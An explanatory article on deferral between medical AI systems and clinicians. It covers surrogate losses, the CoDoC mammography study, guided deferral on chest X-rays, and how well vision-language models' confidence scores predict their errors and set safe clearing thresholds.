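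### Probabilities above 100%

Verma and Nalisnick found a flaw in this surrogate. Dividing the "defer" output by 1 minus itself should give q, the clinician's chance of being right. In the example, 0.44/0.56 recovers the 80%. But nothing in training keeps the "defer" output below one half, and an output of 0.6 gives an impossible estimate of 150%. In a test with simulated experts, 39.4% of images produced an estimate above 100%. The model may still make the right choice in such cases, but a hospital can't use the estimate in a cost formula.

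Their alternative replaces the three linked outputs with three separate yes-or-no classifiers, one of which directly estimates the chance that the clinician is right. This "one-vs-all" loss is also consistent. It cut the expected calibration error of that estimate from 7.6% to 3.0%, even after they capped the older method's estimates at 100%. On 10,015 images of skin lesions, again with a simulated expert, it predicted the expert's errors much more accurately than the older method did, with about the same overall accuracy. Verma and Nalisnick warn that one-vs-all classifiers may perform poorly when data are scarce or one class is much rarer than the others, and both conditions occur in cancer screening.

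### What consistency does not guarantee

A consistency proof applies to unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule, but real models can represent only some rules. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) recounts a 2023 finding that both of these surrogates can fail in a restricted family of models, even if the family contains a classifier and rejector that together make no mistakes. Newer losses, including some that Mao, Mohri and Zhong present in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, have guarantees for both the unrestricted case and this restricted one.

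Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023) note in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* that even a consistent method may improve arbitrarily slowly with more data, and that consistency gives no guarantee for a model that has only nearly minimised the surrogate. They prove a stronger result, a limit on the extra errors that depends on how far training fell short of the best possible loss. This limit can still be loose. If the diagnostic model's training loss is within 0.01 of the best possible, that shortfall alone allows up to √(2 × 0.01), or about 14 percentage points, of extra error, though the true figure may be far smaller.

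The shortage is worse than it looks from the number of cases. Mozannar and Sontag's bound on the error from limited data includes a term that depends on the number of mistakes the expert made rather than the number of cases. At English screening rates, the records of 10,000 women would give a system only about six examples of visible cancers that readers overlooked.

### Leaving the diagnostic model alone

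Joint training requires access to the diagnostic model's internals, which hospitals that buy a model rarely have. Regulators also tend to approve medical AI in a fixed form. Two-stage methods leave the model unchanged and train only the rejector.

In Mao and colleagues' version with one clinician, each training case pulls the rejector towards the AI with a strength of 1 if the AI was right, and towards the clinician with a strength of 1 − c, where c is the penalty for deferring. If c is 0 when the clinician is right and 1 when the clinician is wrong, cases that both got right pull equally in both directions and cases that both got wrong don't pull at all, so the rejector learns whom to prefer from cases where only one of them was right. Raising c to 0.05 for a correct read, to allow for the clinician's time, makes the cases both got right favour the AI slightly. The drawback of this method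 is that the diagnostic model can no longer specialise in what clinicians do badly.

### CoDoC, step by step

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), developed by a team mostly from Google and DeepMind. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described it in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, established by a biopsy or later follow-up. It does not take images as input.

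The system first sets the score above which the AI's answer counts as "cancer". It then looks at how the scores are distributed among past patients with and without cancer, splitting each group by whether the clinician called the case positive. From these four distributions, it estimates whether deferring would do better than accepting the AI's answer at each score, and it defers at the scores where the estimate favors deferring.

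The calculation below uses invented records for 10,000 women, 110 of whom had cancer, grouped into three broad bands. It counts a missed cancer as equal to 100 needless recalls and ignores reading time.

| AI score | AI's answer | Women with cancer | Of these, clinicians recalled | Healthy women | Of these, clinicians recalled | Net gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | normal | 5 | 1 | 6,995 | 140 | −40 |
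| 0.2 to 0.9 | normal | 45 | 35 | 2,855 | 120 | +3,380 |
| Above 0.9 | cancer | 60 | 54 | 40 | 30 | −590 |

In the lowest band, deferring to clinicians finds one more cancer but causes 140 needless recalls, more than the 100 that finding a cancer is worth. In the middle band, deferring finds 35 more cancers and causes 120 needless recalls. In the top band, clinicians would spare 10 healthy women a recall but send home 6 women with cancer. So the AI decides cases in the lowest and top bands and defers those in the middle.

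The decision for the lowest band depends on a single woman's case. If the clinicians had found two of its five cancers instead of one, the net gain would have been +60 and the system would have deferred all 7,000 women. To reduce this noise, CoDoC spreads each past case over neighbouring scores instead of using fixed bands, so the estimated advantage changes smoothly. Dvijotham and colleagues found that this performed almost the same as a direct search for the best thresholds on large sets of records, but better on an American set with only 26 cancers to learn from.

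The weights on sensitivity (λ) and specificity (1 − λ) set the balance between the two kinds of error. Because sensitivity is a rate among the sick and specificity a rate among the healthy, λ also has to reflect how common the disease is. If 1.1% of women have cancer and a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall (M/F = 100), λ should be about 0.53. A hospital that set λ to 0.99, thinking that this meant "100 to 1", would be treating a missed cancer as about 9,000 times as bad as a needless recall.

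### The UK mammography result

Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC on 60,755 British mammograms and tested it on mammograms from 25,856 other women, screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. They compared the results with the original decisions from double reading, with arbitration where needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
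|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false positives | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The main result is 25% fewer false positives with no more missed cancers, and about two-thirds fewer reads per woman, down from 2.1 to 0.7. The specificities in the 2022 version imply a smaller but still large drop in false positives of about 20%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%.

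The other setting would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading but caused about 250 more false positives, or 18 for each extra cancer. That trade is worthwhile at most of the ratios discussed earlier. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the setting's specificity as "non-inferior", but their statistical test allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points. In a programme that recalls about 5% of women, a drop of that size could double the number of recalls.

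They also say that CoDoC was more accurate than double reading when it deferred to a single reader, but neither setting they report beats double reading on both sensitivity and specificity. One setting had a sensitivity of 72.6% and a specificity of 91.8%, and the other had 64.4% and 96.5%.

All of this was simulated on past records, so no woman's mammogram went unread because of CoDoC. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the research "purely theoretical". The simulation assumes that radiologists who read only the deferred third of mammograms would have made the same decisions about them as they did when reading them all.

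CoDoC also can't help when the AI's score doesn't distinguish the cases that clinicians read better than the AI does. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it with five commercial products that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of the products but didn't improve the two most accurate. To test whether better tuning would have helped, they let the system choose up to ten separate deferral regions and train on the test data itself. Training on test data normally inflates results, but the system still gained almost nothing. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

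### Real radiologists, with and without guidance

Most experiments on learning to defer use simulated humans. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tests it on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays from research on how radiologists use AI advice. Up to ten radiologists judged each image, with and without an AI's help. Sun and colleagues used the 14 findings that the AI also covers, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, so each image involves 14 yes-or-no decisions.

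One study compared classic two-stage deferral, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, with a version that adds a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists shown the AI's output | 92.3% |
| Classic two-stage deferral | 92.0% |
| Deferral with the guidance option | 97.5% |

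Classic deferral therefore did no better than the AI alone. The version with guidance deferred 38% of decisions and removed about two-thirds of the errors made by the best single option. That improvement is impressive, but several details make it hard to interpret.

The rejector seems to have learned about findings rather than patients. Sun and colleagues tried 40 combinations of rejector and input, and one that received only the name of the finding also reached 97.5%. That rejector can't distinguish one X-ray from another, so it amounts to a list of 14 findings with the best decision-maker for each. Adding general image features to the same rejector lowered its accuracy to 94.4%. A list like this could be useful, but it can't identify which patients are difficult to diagnose.

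It might not save much work either. If the list sends five of the 14 findings to a radiologist, it sends the same five for every X-ray, so the radiologist still has to open every image.

The comparison with classic deferral is also doubtful. If the AI and unaided radiologists are good at different findings, a list that chose between the two should have gained something as well. Sun and colleagues suggest that the classic version overfitted, learning quirks of a small training set. If so, part of the 5.5-point gap is due to failed training rather than the value of guidance.

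Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues merged their answers into one composite radiologist to have enough data. The composite doesn't correspond to any real radiologist, and a rejector trained on it can't tell a strong reader from a weak one. Sun and colleagues also report only accuracy, which means little when most findings are absent from most X-rays.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger sets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. Classic deferral reached 95.0% and 95.3%, and the version with guidance reached 98.8% and 96.9%. The radiologists' unaided readings were real, but nobody had recorded their readings with AI help. Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the guided radiologist by flipping correct answers at a different rate for each finding. They chose the rates so that overall accuracies were almost equal but the best decision-maker varied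 by finding, a pattern that a rejector can exploit. The results show that the method finds this pattern when it exists, but not that the pattern exists in a clinic.

On Collab-CXR, a small neural network trained with a standard loss to predict whether each option would be right did better than one trained with Mao and colleagues' formal loss, which reached 94.4% at best. This doesn't contradict the theory, which applies to unlimited data, but it suggests that a consistency proof is a poor reason for a hospital with a few hundred cases to choose a method.

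### Guided deferral with language models

*Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) argues that an ordinary deferral system leaves clinicians without help on the hardest cases, and that people may rely too heavily on its answers to the rest. The paper proposes the guidance option, in which the machine never decides and only supplies text to guide the person who does. A clinician must then read every case, so this option gives up any saving from cases the machine would otherwise handle alone.

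Strong and colleagues' language model passes only the uncertain reports to clinicians, with its reasons for and against the diagnosis. It gives one probability in its written answer, and a small network that reads the model's internal activity produces another. On 540 test questions about spinal MRI reports, the written probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for the internal ones. The internal probabilities were also better at ranking errors. A hospital that can see only a model's text would have to rely on the less accurate written probabilities.

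In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who weren't specialists in spinal disorders answered the 30 most uncertain questions. They answered each question first, and saw the model's reasoning only if its answer differed from theirs. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with this guidance than the model did alone. They were more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

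Some of this gain may have come from learning that the model disagreed, rather than from its reasons. A comparison group that was told of the disagreement but not the reasons would have separated the two effects. Advice may also have helped the participants more than it would help a spinal radiologist. The system doesn't learn from clinicians when to defer. It defers based on its own uncertainty, so it could make the same mistake as the rule that handed over cases with dense breasts.

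### Scarce records and changing clinicians

Training a rejector requires cases with a record of the AI's output, an independent clinician's decision and the correct answer. Hospitals seldom keep all three. Madras and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag, and Verma and Nalisnick all simulated their medical experts. Sun and colleagues describe Collab-CXR as the only suitable public dataset they could find.

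Developers with only a small set of records can train a model on them to predict when the expert will be wrong, then use its predictions to fill in the missing expert decisions. Mozannar and Sontag tried this on photographs, with human labels for about 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. Accuracy rose to 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the separate-confidence method. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, because human errors tend to follow common patterns. The CoDoC study gives this some support, because its rejector improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader in the UK test set, including readers whose decisions it had not learned from. But all the readers worked in the same screening programme, so the result may not hold for clinicians with different training.

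Automatic clearing makes the shortage worse, because the hospital stops learning how its clinicians would have done on the women the AI clears. Sending a random sample of these women to a reader would continue to provide these records, but each read takes time that the system was supposed to save.

Clinicians also change as they gain experience, move to other hospitals and get tired, and deferral alters the mix of cases they see. In the CoDoC example, they would go from reading 10,000 women, of whom 1 in 91 has cancer, to reading 2,900, of whom 1 in 64 does. They might become more alert, or they might miss more because every case is difficult. The estimate that they would find 35 of the 45 cancers in the middle band comes from past records of clinicians who were also reading the easy cases.

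## How well do medical models know when they are wrong?

The cost formulas assume that the model's probability of disease is correct, and CoDoC's only information about an image is the AI's score. Both depend on a number that the AI system must produce for each case, and developers can obtain that number in several ways.

### Where a confidence score comes from

An image classifier gives each possible diagnosis a raw number, and the softmax formula converts these numbers into *output probabilities*. It takes the exponential of each raw number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all the diagnoses. If "normal", "benign lump" and "cancer" get raw numbers of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the model's confidence in "normal" is about 84%. The probabilities add up to 100% even if the image shows none of the three.

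*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that a language model writes its answer one token at a time and, unlike a classifier, doesn't provide an explicit probability for each diagnosis. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can apply softmax to the model's raw scores for the letters A to D to get a probability for each option. This is harder for a free-text diagnosis, because the probability is split among many phrasings of the same answer.

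An *ensemble* is a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points. The average of their predictions gives a probability, and disagreement among them suggests uncertainty. Training five models takes about five times as much computation as training one, so developers sometimes use *dropout* instead, which runs a single network on the same image several times and switches off a random part of the network each time. Both methods miss errors that all the versions share, and shared errors are likely when the versions learned from the same data.

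The equivalent for a language model is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues did this in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) with *vision-language models*, which take both images and text as input. They collected 20 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 17 of the 20 answers are "pneumothorax", the confidence is 85%. But a model can give the same wrong answer all 20 times, and its confidence would then be 100%.

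Asking the model how confident it is takes fewer resources. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, sent each model a medical question, then sent the question back with the model's answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. This method works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are secret. But the score is itself generated text, and Byun and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect how well the model follows instructions. On American medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that output probabilities were better calibrated overall than stated confidence for every model tested, although the difference was small for GPT-4o.

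The last method is to train a separate *error predictor* on the model's right and wrong answers. Strong and colleagues' network for MRI reports is one such predictor.

### Judging the score

Expected calibration error becomes unreliable when a model gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%, because most confidence bins are then almost empty. Byun and colleagues therefore prefer a version that puts the same number of answers in every bin.

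The usual measure of error ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and ranking no better than chance gives 0.5.

A *risk-coverage curve* is closer to what a hospital needs. It shows how the error rate among accepted answers changes as answers are added from most to least confident. The table gives an example with ten invented cases.

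| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 97% | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 96% | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 93% | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 90% | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 85% | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 80% | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 70% | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 65% | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 55% | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

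If the hospital tolerates errors in 20% of the cases the AI decides, the AI can decide seven of the ten. If it tolerates 10%, the AI can decide only two. Most of this drop comes from the wrong answer the AI gave with 96% confidence. If the AI had been 50% confident in that answer, it could have decided six cases at the 10% limit.

Averaging the last column gives an area under the curve of 0.19. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have an area of 0.06, and a random one would average 0.30. The AUROC is 0.71, because the right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Neither number shows that the ranking goes wrong near the top of the list, where the AI would be deciding cases alone.

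Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) measure that part of the list directly in *When Confidence Fails*. Their "unsafe confident error rate" is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a confidence at or above a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, the rate is one in ten for the cases in the table.

All these measures count a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so a hospital would need to weight the two errors differently before drawing the curve, or draw separate curves for "normal" and "cancer" answers.

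### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests general-purpose AI models on difficult radiology cases. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of the lab's test, which measured accuracy on 50 cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model got 51% right on the same cases, and averaged 57% over three runs at a higher reasoning setting.

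RadLE 2.0 (2026) also tests whether a model can tell when to leave a diagnosis to a human. Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists took the 200-case test, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

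The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758. Three different models led on the lab's three measures:

| What the measure rewards | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (the main score) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Accuracy alone | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
| Readiness to hand over | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

The handover measure combines how reliable the model's answers are, how many cases it answers, and whether it passes uncertain cases to a specialist.

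The highest score any model achieved on the main measure was 758, so Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 230 points below the radiologists despite being nearly as accurate. Most of that gap must therefore come from how it used the confidence scale. The 200 cases carry 2,000 points in total, or 10 each, so replacing about 24 fully confident wrong answers with "I don't know" would be enough to gain 230 points. According to The Decoder, the lab believes several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less. The worst were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained specifically for medicine. They answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

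Models with the same main score can differ in ways that matter for deferral. Suppose one model answers 124 of 200 cases with full confidence, gets 100 right and 24 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 76. It scores 760. A model that answers all 200 with full confidence and gets 138 right also scores 760. The first model is wrong in 19% of the cases it decides and the second in 31%, but the second leaves no cases for the radiologists.

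The scoring also sets a lenient standard for answering. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, a guess is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.5. A model that did well by this standard could still answer far too often for a hospital where the potential harms require a 99.9% threshold. The lab plans to add models on a rolling basis, so the ranking may change quickly.

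### Answers that barely use the image

A vision-language model can sometimes answer a question about a scan without using the scan. If the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" was "no" for most chest X-rays in its training data, the model can answer "no" from the wording alone. Its answer may then stay the same when someone replaces the scan with a blank image. This is dangerous for deferral because the wording can make the model confident about a patient whose scan it effectively didn't use.

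Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, asked how much work such models could do alone at a fixed error rate. They compared seven confidence methods on five open-weight models. Three rely on prompts, including P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. The other four predict errors from the model's internal activity. One of these, BICR, is trained on pairs of real and blacked-out images, with a penalty when confidence stays high without the image. All four were trained on everyday photographs, so the medical images were new to them.

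The table gives the largest share of answers the models could have given alone while keeping errors at or below a limit. It uses the best of the seven methods in each column.

| Test set | Accuracy | Share at 20% error | Share at 10% error | Share at 20% error with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (radiology) | 60.9% | 34.6% | 12.1% | 76.1% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many specialties) | 47.2% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 59.0% |
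| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 39.5% | 1.3% | 0% | 49.4% |

The last column, accuracy divided by 0.8, is the share of answers that a perfect ranking would accept. Such a ranking would accept every right answer first, then add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the accepted answers. On the pathology questions, the models were accurate enough for half the answers to be accepted at that limit, but no confidence score allowed more than a tiny part of that half to be accepted.

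Even the 34.6% is less useful than it looks. On SLAKE, the models could name the type of scan within the 20% limit without deferring any questions, but a hospital already knows the scan type, and no questions about abnormalities met the limit. The shares also rely on the cut-off that worked best on the test answers, while a hospital would have to choose its cut-off in advance. A later revision of the paper lowered the share of work that could be automated.

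Calibration error is a poor basis for choosing between methods. P(True) had a calibration error of 0.32 on GMAI-MMBench. Temperature scaling reduced this to about the level of the error predictors, but the share of answers that could go through without deferral stayed at zero. AUROC was also similar across methods, at 0.62 for P(True) and 0.63 for BICR. The methods differed mainly in how often they were confident in wrong answers. P(True) gave more than 80% confidence to between 41% and 45% of its wrong answers, compared with 1% to 4% for BICR.

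It is less clear whether any of the methods can detect when a model doesn't use the image. Some SLAKE questions test general knowledge and don't require the image. BICR's average confidence was 7.4 points lower on those than on questions about the image, while P(True)'s was only 2.2 points lower. But average confidence also fell by 6.5 points for another error predictor, which had no training on blacked-out images, so BICR's training on such images may not explain much of its drop. The paper's later revision also contradicts its original conclusion about which methods detect an unused image.

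### Inflated confidence

The simplest failure is general overconfidence. Byun and colleagues found it in all eight open-weight vision-language models they tested on medical images. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were no better calibrated. In the Qwen3-VL family, the gap was 30 points for the smallest model, 34 for the middle one and 30 for the largest. Asking the models to reason step by step helped little or not at all.

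Recalibrating the stated confidence scores helped far more. Platt scaling does this by using cases with known answers to fit a curve that converts each score into a more accurate one. For the medium-sized models, it cut the average calibration error from 0.24 to 0.04 on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open questions.

This failure has shrunk in commercial language models. Boie and colleagues gave six of them the same 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, drawn from a set based on Indian medical entrance exams.

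| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's calibration error was half that of GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table. Tahermazandarani and colleagues, who used 500 questions from the same set, found that GPT-5 was slightly underconfident while GPT-4o was still overconfident.

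But a newer model isn't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which is not specifically medical, uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. In every model family, the larger model scored better than the smaller one from the same generation. A hospital that switches to a cheaper version of the same product can therefore end up with a worse-calibrated model without noticing.

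Calibration also varies between subjects, which averages hide. In Boie and colleagues' study, the mean calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of the measured error is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an apparent error of about 0.02 or more on 100 questions.

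Calibration error counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A model that gave every answer 90% confidence and was always right would have a calibration error of 0.10 and no wrong answers. Boie and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they suggest that a calibration error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong answer in every ten.

### Poor error ranking

Recalibration doesn't fix poor ranking. In Byun and colleagues' study, the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence on questions with fixed answers was 0.600 both before and after Platt scaling. Adding new information, a measure of how much the model's output changes when the image is altered, raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the eight models.

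*Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study using the Chinese nurse licensing exam, shows how a deferral rule would fail when a model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well. GPT-4o answered 166 of 237 questions correctly and got 71 wrong. It gave a confidence of 8 or higher to 165 of the right answers and 67 of the wrong ones. A rule that deferred every answer with a confidence below 8 would have deferred only five answers, four of them wrong, and missed the other 67 errors.

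The pattern was similar when three language models answered patients' questions about radiology reports. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124. The models gave 88.4% of their worst answers with high confidence, and this share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

These are mostly older or smaller models, and there is little direct evidence that newer ones are better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Lower calibration errors and better Brier scores don't show this. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21, while one that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a score of 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is more accurate.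 Since each model gives every case the same confidence, a hospital can't use that confidence to choose which cases to defer.

More frequent refusals also don't necessarily mean that a model has become better at recognizing its errors. The Decoder reports that Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false answers fell by nearly half because the model refuses more often. The model may now rank its answers more accurately by how likely they are to be wrong, or it may apply a stricter cut-off to the same ranking. A risk-coverage curve would show which, because a stricter cut-off moves the model along its existing curve while a better ranking lowers the curve.

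### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

A confidence score can be well calibrated and rank errors well on ordinary patients, yet fail on a rare disease or an unusual scan. Such failures barely change average measures. If a model read 100,000 scans a year, and 1% were unfamiliar and it got all of those wrong at 95% confidence, these 1,000 errors would add less than 0.01 to its calibration error.

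*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* tested four medical vision-language models on unfamiliar cases made with corrupted images, noisy text and images that didn't match the question, and found that they produced confident wrong answers. BICR was less well calibrated on rarer types of imaging. Its calibration error on GMAI-MMBench was 0.11 when every case counted equally but 0.22 when every type of imaging did. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also found that confidence tended to be worse at separating correct answers from errors in specialties where the models were less accurate, which is where a hospital most needs it. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.74 across specialties in GMAI-MMBench and 0.88 across body regions in SLAKE.

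Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right answer to each multiple-choice question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models kept choosing one of the remaining wrong answers with high confidence, while others were better at abstaining. The test is a little unfair, since a good doctor could still work out the missing answer from the question. But if a model is confident in a wrong option under those conditions, it would be hard to use its confidence to decide safely when to defer.

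In another test, they kept the answers the same and added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete". Accuracy hardly changed, which is the right result because the warnings didn't remove any details.

Whether newer models do better on unfamiliar cases depends on the model. The Decoder reports that Grok 4.5 gives more false answers than its predecessor because, although it has more knowledge, it is also more confident when it is wrong. *ConfidenceBench* reports a more encouraging result on questions that nobody could know the answer to. The best models usually gave 25% confidence, the level the test assigns to "I don't know", even though their guesses were right more often than that.

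A model can often tell from a question's wording that the answer is unknowable, but it has no such cue when a rare tumour resembles normal tissue. RadLE 2.0 comes closer to testing the second situation, and several leading commercial models still made many highly confident misdiagnoses on it.

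## How should the threshold allow for errors in the model's confidence?

In the mammography example, whose figures are all invented, the clearing threshold was a 0.10% risk of cancer. That threshold is right only if about 1 in 1,000 women with that score have cancer. A model's risk estimates can be on the wrong scale, too noisy, or badly wrong for a few women, and each failure needs a different correction.

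### Risks on the wrong scale

If every woman's true risk is three times the model's stated risk, a woman with a stated risk of 0.10% has a true risk of 0.30%. Clearing her has an expected loss of 0.30, against 0.14 for deferring her. The hospital should therefore clear only women with a stated risk below 0.033%. If the model instead overstated risk threefold, the right cut-off would be a stated risk of 0.30%, and leaving it at 0.10% would cause unnecessary reads.

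The factor can't be three everywhere, because a stated risk of 40% would become 120%. Platt scaling avoids this by working with odds. In its usual form, it converts a stated risk q into a corrected risk p through

**log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b × log[q/(1 − q)]**

and chooses a and b to fit past cases with known outcomes. With b = 1 and a = 1.1, everyone's odds triple. Isotonic regression assumes less and fits a staircase that can only rise with the score. Platt scaling leaves the order of the women unchanged, so recalibrating the scores and keeping the 0.10% cut-off clears the same women as keeping the scores and moving the cut-off to 0.033%.

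The past cases have to be local, because the error depends on the hospital's scanners and patients, and they have to include many low-scoring women. At a prevalence of 0.7%, about 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, which is enough to estimate the overall scale to within about 25%. But most of those 70 women have high scores. If 3,000 of the 10,000 have a true risk of 0.05%, only one or two of them have cancer, so the low end of a Platt curve is mostly extrapolated from the high end.

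Few hospitals have enough records to do much better. HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* reports that a team in San Francisco analysed more than 114,000 archived mammograms to tune thresholds for Mirai, which is used there to select women for faster tests, not to clear anyone. Outcomes also take years to collect, because an interval cancer may appear up to three years after the mammogram. A hospital that has just replaced its scanners has no outcomes from the new ones.

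### Noisy estimates

Noise alone doesn't change the threshold. The expected loss from each action is linear in risk, so only the average risk at each score matters. If half the women with a stated risk of 0.08% have a true risk of 0.04% and half have a true risk of 0.12%, the hospital should still clear them all, unless it can tell the two groups apart.

Errors in small probabilities are often multiplicative, which raises the average true risk above the stated risk. If the true risk is equally likely to be a third of the stated risk or three times as high, it averages 1.67 times the stated risk, and the cut-off falls to 0.06%. Selection has a similar effect, since some women fall below a low cut-off only because the model underestimated their risk.

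A hospital with enough outcome data could correct both effects by recalibrating. Otherwise it has to guess, and the argument for a safety margin is that wrongly clearing a woman can lose much more than wrongly deferring her. An unnecessary deferral loses at most 0.08, from the read and the chance of a needless recall. Clearing a woman who should have had a read loses 0.16 if her risk is 0.3% and 0.72 if it is 1%.

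One way to set the margin is to sort past cases into bands by score and compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit of the risk in each band. The table uses a one-sided 95% limit, which means that if a band's true risk were above its limit, the chance of seeing as few cancers as were observed would be less than 5%.

| Stated risk | Women | Cancers | Observed risk | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
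| Below 0.02% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | 10,000 | 3 | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| 0.04% to 0.07% | 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 0.07% to 0.10% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% | 0.16% |

All four bands are safe to clear if judged on observed risk alone. Only the first two have upper limits below 0.10%, so the margin lowers the cut-off to 0.04%. With ten times as many women and the same observed risks, the third band would also pass, with an upper limit of 0.07%, and the fourth would narrowly fail, with an upper limit of 0.11%.

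This margin is more cautious than minimizing expected loss requires. If the third band's true risk is 0.06%, deferring all 10,000 women is worse than clearing them by the equivalent of 320 needless recalls. If the true risk is as high as the upper limit, deferring them is better by only about 150. A hospital that cares only about expected loss would therefore clear the band. The margin suits a hospital that wants to be confident that no band it clears is above the threshold. This is reasonable because an error in a band's estimated risk affects every woman in it for as long as the rule is in use.

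A short record with no errors is weak evidence that risk is low. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) gives the minimum number of error-free cases needed to claim that risk is below a limit δ. This minimum is log η / log(1 − δ), rounded up, where η is the allowed chance of a false claim. Showing with 95% confidence that a band's risk is below 0.10% takes 2,995 women with no cancers. Even if the band's true risk were 0.05%, the chance of finding no cancers among that many women would be only 22%.

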